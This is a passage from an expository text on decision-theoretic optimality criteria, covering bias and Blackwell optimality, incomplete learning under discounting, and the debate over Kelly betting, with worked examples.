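Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call average reward "underselective" because it ignores what happens over any finite period. In their example, a warehouse manager could order stock in any way for any finite time, then switch to a rule with the lowest average cost, and still be optimal. Similarly, in a bandit problem, all policies with sublinear regret have the same average payoff in the limit, whether their regret grows in proportion to ln T or √T.

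Three finer criteria separate the two streams.

- The *bias* of a policy is the sum, over all stages, of its expected reward minus its long-run average. It is 9 for the first stream and −1 for the second. A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average.
- A policy is *overtaking optimal* if, against every other policy, the lower limit of its lead in total expected reward is at least zero. The first stream leads by 10 after every stage.
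- A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it maximises discounted reward for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. The first stream is worth 10 more than the second for every γ.

Overtaking is perhaps the most natural of these criteria, but an overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) includes a small example in which the player's first choice gives either the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … or c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first stream's total reward is higher by 2 − c after every odd stage and lower by c after every even one. If c is between 0 and 2, the stream with the higher total changes at every stage, so neither overtakes the other.

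Averaging the lead over time solves the problem. The average lead is 1 − c, so the player should choose the first stream if c is less than 1. In problems with finitely many states and actions, this *average overtaking* criterion agrees with bias optimality.

Jonsson also gives a reason to accept it, based on five conditions on how a player ranks streams. One is that a higher reward at any stage is an improvement if no other reward falls, which average reward violates. Another is that swapping the rewards of two stages makes no difference. If a policy is optimal among stationary policies (those that choose by the current state alone) under a ranking that meets all five conditions, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

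Blackwell optimality also depends on when rewards arrive. The streams "1, then 0 forever" and "0, then 1, then 0 forever" have the same average and the same bias, and their running totals are equal from the second stage on. But the first has discounted value 1 and the second has discounted value γ. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality. For each d = −1, 0, 1, …, the criterion compares two policies by multiplying the difference in their discounted values by (1 − γ)^(−d) and letting γ tend to 1. Average reward corresponds to d = −1 and bias to d = 0, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every d.

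| Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in discounted value | Lowest d that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 0.9 forever | 0.1/(1 − γ) | −1 |
| 10 once, then 1 forever | 0 once, then 1 forever | 10 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 forever | 0, then 1, then 0 forever | 1 − γ | 1 |

No single discount factor is close enough to 1 to guarantee a Blackwell-optimal choice in every problem. Suppose a player can choose between "0 once, then 1 forever" and "0.9 forever". The first is worth γ/(1 − γ) and the second 0.9/(1 − γ), so the preference switches at γ = 0.9. A player with γ = 0.8 takes the steady 0.9, while the Blackwell-optimal choice is to wait for the 1. If the steady stream pays 0.999 instead, the player prefers to wait only when γ is above 0.999.

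For any one problem with finitely many states and actions, some discount factor γ is close enough to 1 that a policy optimal at γ stays optimal at every higher discount factor below 1. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, exists. The discounted value of a stationary policy from a given starting state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two such policies are either identical or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, their ranking by value from each starting state stops changing beyond some γ below 1.

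Before that point it can change many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three first actions, worth

1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The first action is best for discount factors γ up to 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 on, except that the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. Even with only two policies, one can make the preference switch at any even number of chosen discount factors. So a policy that is optimal at two discount factors may be a poor choice between them.

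The value of γ above which the order is fixed can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) has to be of order 2^(n/3), or roughly a billion for 90 states. They prove bounds that one can calculate from the number of states, the size of the rewards (as whole numbers) and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. A player who doesn't know these quantities cannot tell whether a given γ is high enough.

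When a problem ends in success or failure, Blackwell optimality ranks policies by their probability of success, then by speed. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.9 after 10 steps and another with probability 0.8 after 2 steps. Their discounted values are 0.9γ¹⁰ and 0.8γ², so the longer plan is better only for γ above about 0.985. A third plan that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 12 steps is never best. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the criterion this way to select the shortest policy among those with the highest accuracy.

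### Discounting and incomplete learning

With a fixed discount factor, a player may do best to stop learning before knowing for certain which arm is better. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky arm is equally likely to be good or bad. A good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a bad arm always gives 0. A single win proves that the risky arm is good, and the player then uses it forever. Each failure makes it more likely that the arm is bad.

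After three failures, the probability that the arm is good is about 6%. A fourth pull would lower the expected immediate payoff by about 0.46. It would reveal a good arm with probability 0.036, which would raise the payoff by 0.1 per stage from then on, or about 9.9 in total when discounted at γ = 0.99. The expected gain of 0.36 is smaller than the immediate loss, so the player should switch to the safe arm permanently.

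If the arm is in fact good, the player makes this mistake with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%.

| Discount factor | Failures before the player gives up | Probability of giving up a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 6.4% |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0.4% |

In those runs the average payoff stays at 0.5 instead of 0.6 and the regret grows linearly, so the optimal policy under discounting fails the average criterion with positive probability. A player who keeps testing the risky arm, but less and less often, will almost surely find out that it is good. This policy succeeds under the average criterion because the tests don't lower the long-run average payoff. But it isn't optimal under discounting, since each test lowers the expected discounted payoff at the time.

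In a 1974 study of a seller experimenting with prices, Michael Rothschild discovered that a Bayesian who maximises discounted payoff does not necessarily pull the best arm infinitely often (recounted in Keskin and Zeevi, 2017, *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*). He called this *incomplete learning*.

Keskin and Zeevi study a player who doesn't plan ahead, but at each stage estimates an unknown parameter from the data and acts as if the estimate were right. If an estimate leads to an action whose results don't depend on the parameter, the new data can't correct it. They prove that the estimates can converge to such an uninformative value, and be wrong, with positive probability. Random fluctuations in the parameter don't necessarily prevent this, but a fast enough drift away from the uninformative value does. The player can also avoid the problem, without forced exploration,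 by limiting how much past data each estimate uses.

The conflict between discounting and complete learning nearly disappears if we judge a policy only at the first stage and accept a tiny loss. In the example with γ = 0.99, suppose the player gives up after three failures but schedules rare further tests from stage 1,000 on. Discounted to the first stage, all these tests together lower the total reward by at most about 0.002, compared with a total of 50 from always using the safe arm. But at stage 1,000, the loss from a test, discounted to that stage, is again about 0.11, and a discounting player would rather put the test off.

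*Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2009) requires a policy to do well by discounted payoff after every history, and shows that policies with low average regret can fail this test. Suppose a player forecasts sun or rain each day and earns 1 for a correct forecast. The first 1,000 days are sunny and all later days are rainy. A player who picks the forecast with the better average past success keeps predicting sun until about day 2,000, when rain has been as common as sun. By then the player has made 1,000 correct forecasts, as many as either fixed forecast would have, so regret is zero. But on day 1,001, the player faces 1,000 days of wrong forecasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, those days carry more than 99.99% of the weight in the discounted payoff from that day on.

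The proposed solution is to give older payoffs less weight, multiplying the weight of each past payoff by some α < 1 per stage. The best α is about 1 − ½√(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor for future payoffs, so α is about 0.95 for δ = 0.99. With two forecasts to choose from and δ = 0.999999, the expected discounted payoff after any history falls short of the better forecast's by at most 6.5% of the payoff range.

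This player in turn fails the average criterion in a stable environment. If each day is independently sunny with probability 2/3, the best policy is to always predict sun, and a player who weights all past days equally eventually does so. The player with α = 0.95 typically switches to predicting rain after six rainy days in a row. Such runs keep occurring, so this player never stops making that mistake.

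### Betting for growth

In the last case, the player knows all the probabilities. They start with a wealth of 1 and can stake any fraction of their current wealth on each of a series of bets. They win each bet with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A win adds the stake to their wealth, and a loss subtracts it.

Staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f per bet, which is highest at f = 1. A player who stakes everything every time has an expected wealth of 1.2ⁿ times the starting wealth after n bets. But the probability of having any money left is only 0.6ⁿ, so ruin is almost certain in the long run.

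John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximising the growth rate of wealth instead. By the strong law of large numbers, the logarithm of wealth divided by the number of bets almost surely tends to

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The derivative is zero when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so the best stake is f = 1/5. Here are the results of 100 bets at various stakes.

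| Stake | Growth rate G(f) | Median wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0150 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0.4 | −0.0024 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0 | 83 million |

With a stake of 0.4, wealth almost surely tends to zero, while its mean grows by 8% per bet. A few extreme runs account for the mean, as they did for the g-forcing policy, which had tiny regret in almost every run but huge expected regret.

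Leo Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that if another policy's total expected log growth falls behind that of Kelly's policy by an unbounded amount, the ratio of Kelly's wealth to the other policy's almost surely tends to infinity. Breiman also showed that no policy's expected time to reach a distant wealth target is shorter than Kelly's by more than a bounded amount.

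In this example, a short calculation gives a bound for all times at once. Suppose a rival stakes f on some bet while the Kelly player stakes 1/5. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly player's changes on average by the factor

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 1,

whatever f is. The ratio is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, even if the rival varies the stake in response to past results. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the rival is ever ten times as rich as the Kelly player is at most one in ten.

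However, a rival who always stakes 0.1 of their wealth grows it only slightly more slowly, so the Kelly player needs about 1,050 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead. There is also a risk, between 40% and 50%, that the Kelly player's wealth will at some point fall to half its initial value or less.

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but argued that a player need not prefer a policy just because it almost certainly ends up ahead. The other policy may win by so much in the few runs where it does better that it has a higher expected utility.

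A player who values wealth by its square root does best to stake 5/13 of it, or about 0.385, on each bet, however many bets remain. After 1,000 bets, the Kelly player, who stakes 1/5, is richer than this player with probability about 99.9%. But the average square root of wealth is more than 100 times as high with a stake of 5/13. About half of that higher average comes from runs with at least 692 wins, which together have a probability of around one in a billion. A more cautious player, who values wealth w at −1/w, should stake only about 0.1. Samuelson argued that a long series of bets gives neither player a reason to change the stake to 1/5.

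Defenders of the Kelly policy, such as the mathematician and investor Edward Thorp, replied that their case rests on what the policy does, not on everyone valuing wealth by its logarithm. For example, the policy almost surely outgrows essentially different policies and reaches distant targets quickly. This reply answers the charge of a mathematical fallacy, but it gives Samuelson's square-root player no reason to switch to it.

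In *Investment for the Long Run* (1976), Harry Markowitz replied differently, by applying utility to the growth rate instead of to final wealth. Here the average growth factor per bet always lies between 0 and 2, so rare runs can't dominate its mean. If a player's utility is a continuous, increasing function of that factor, then for a long enough series of bets the Kelly stake has a higher expected utility than any other fixed stake. The disagreement is therefore about what the player should value. Someone who will spend the final wealth may reasonably care about its size, and a billionfold gain in one run can then outweigh a small loss in many others.
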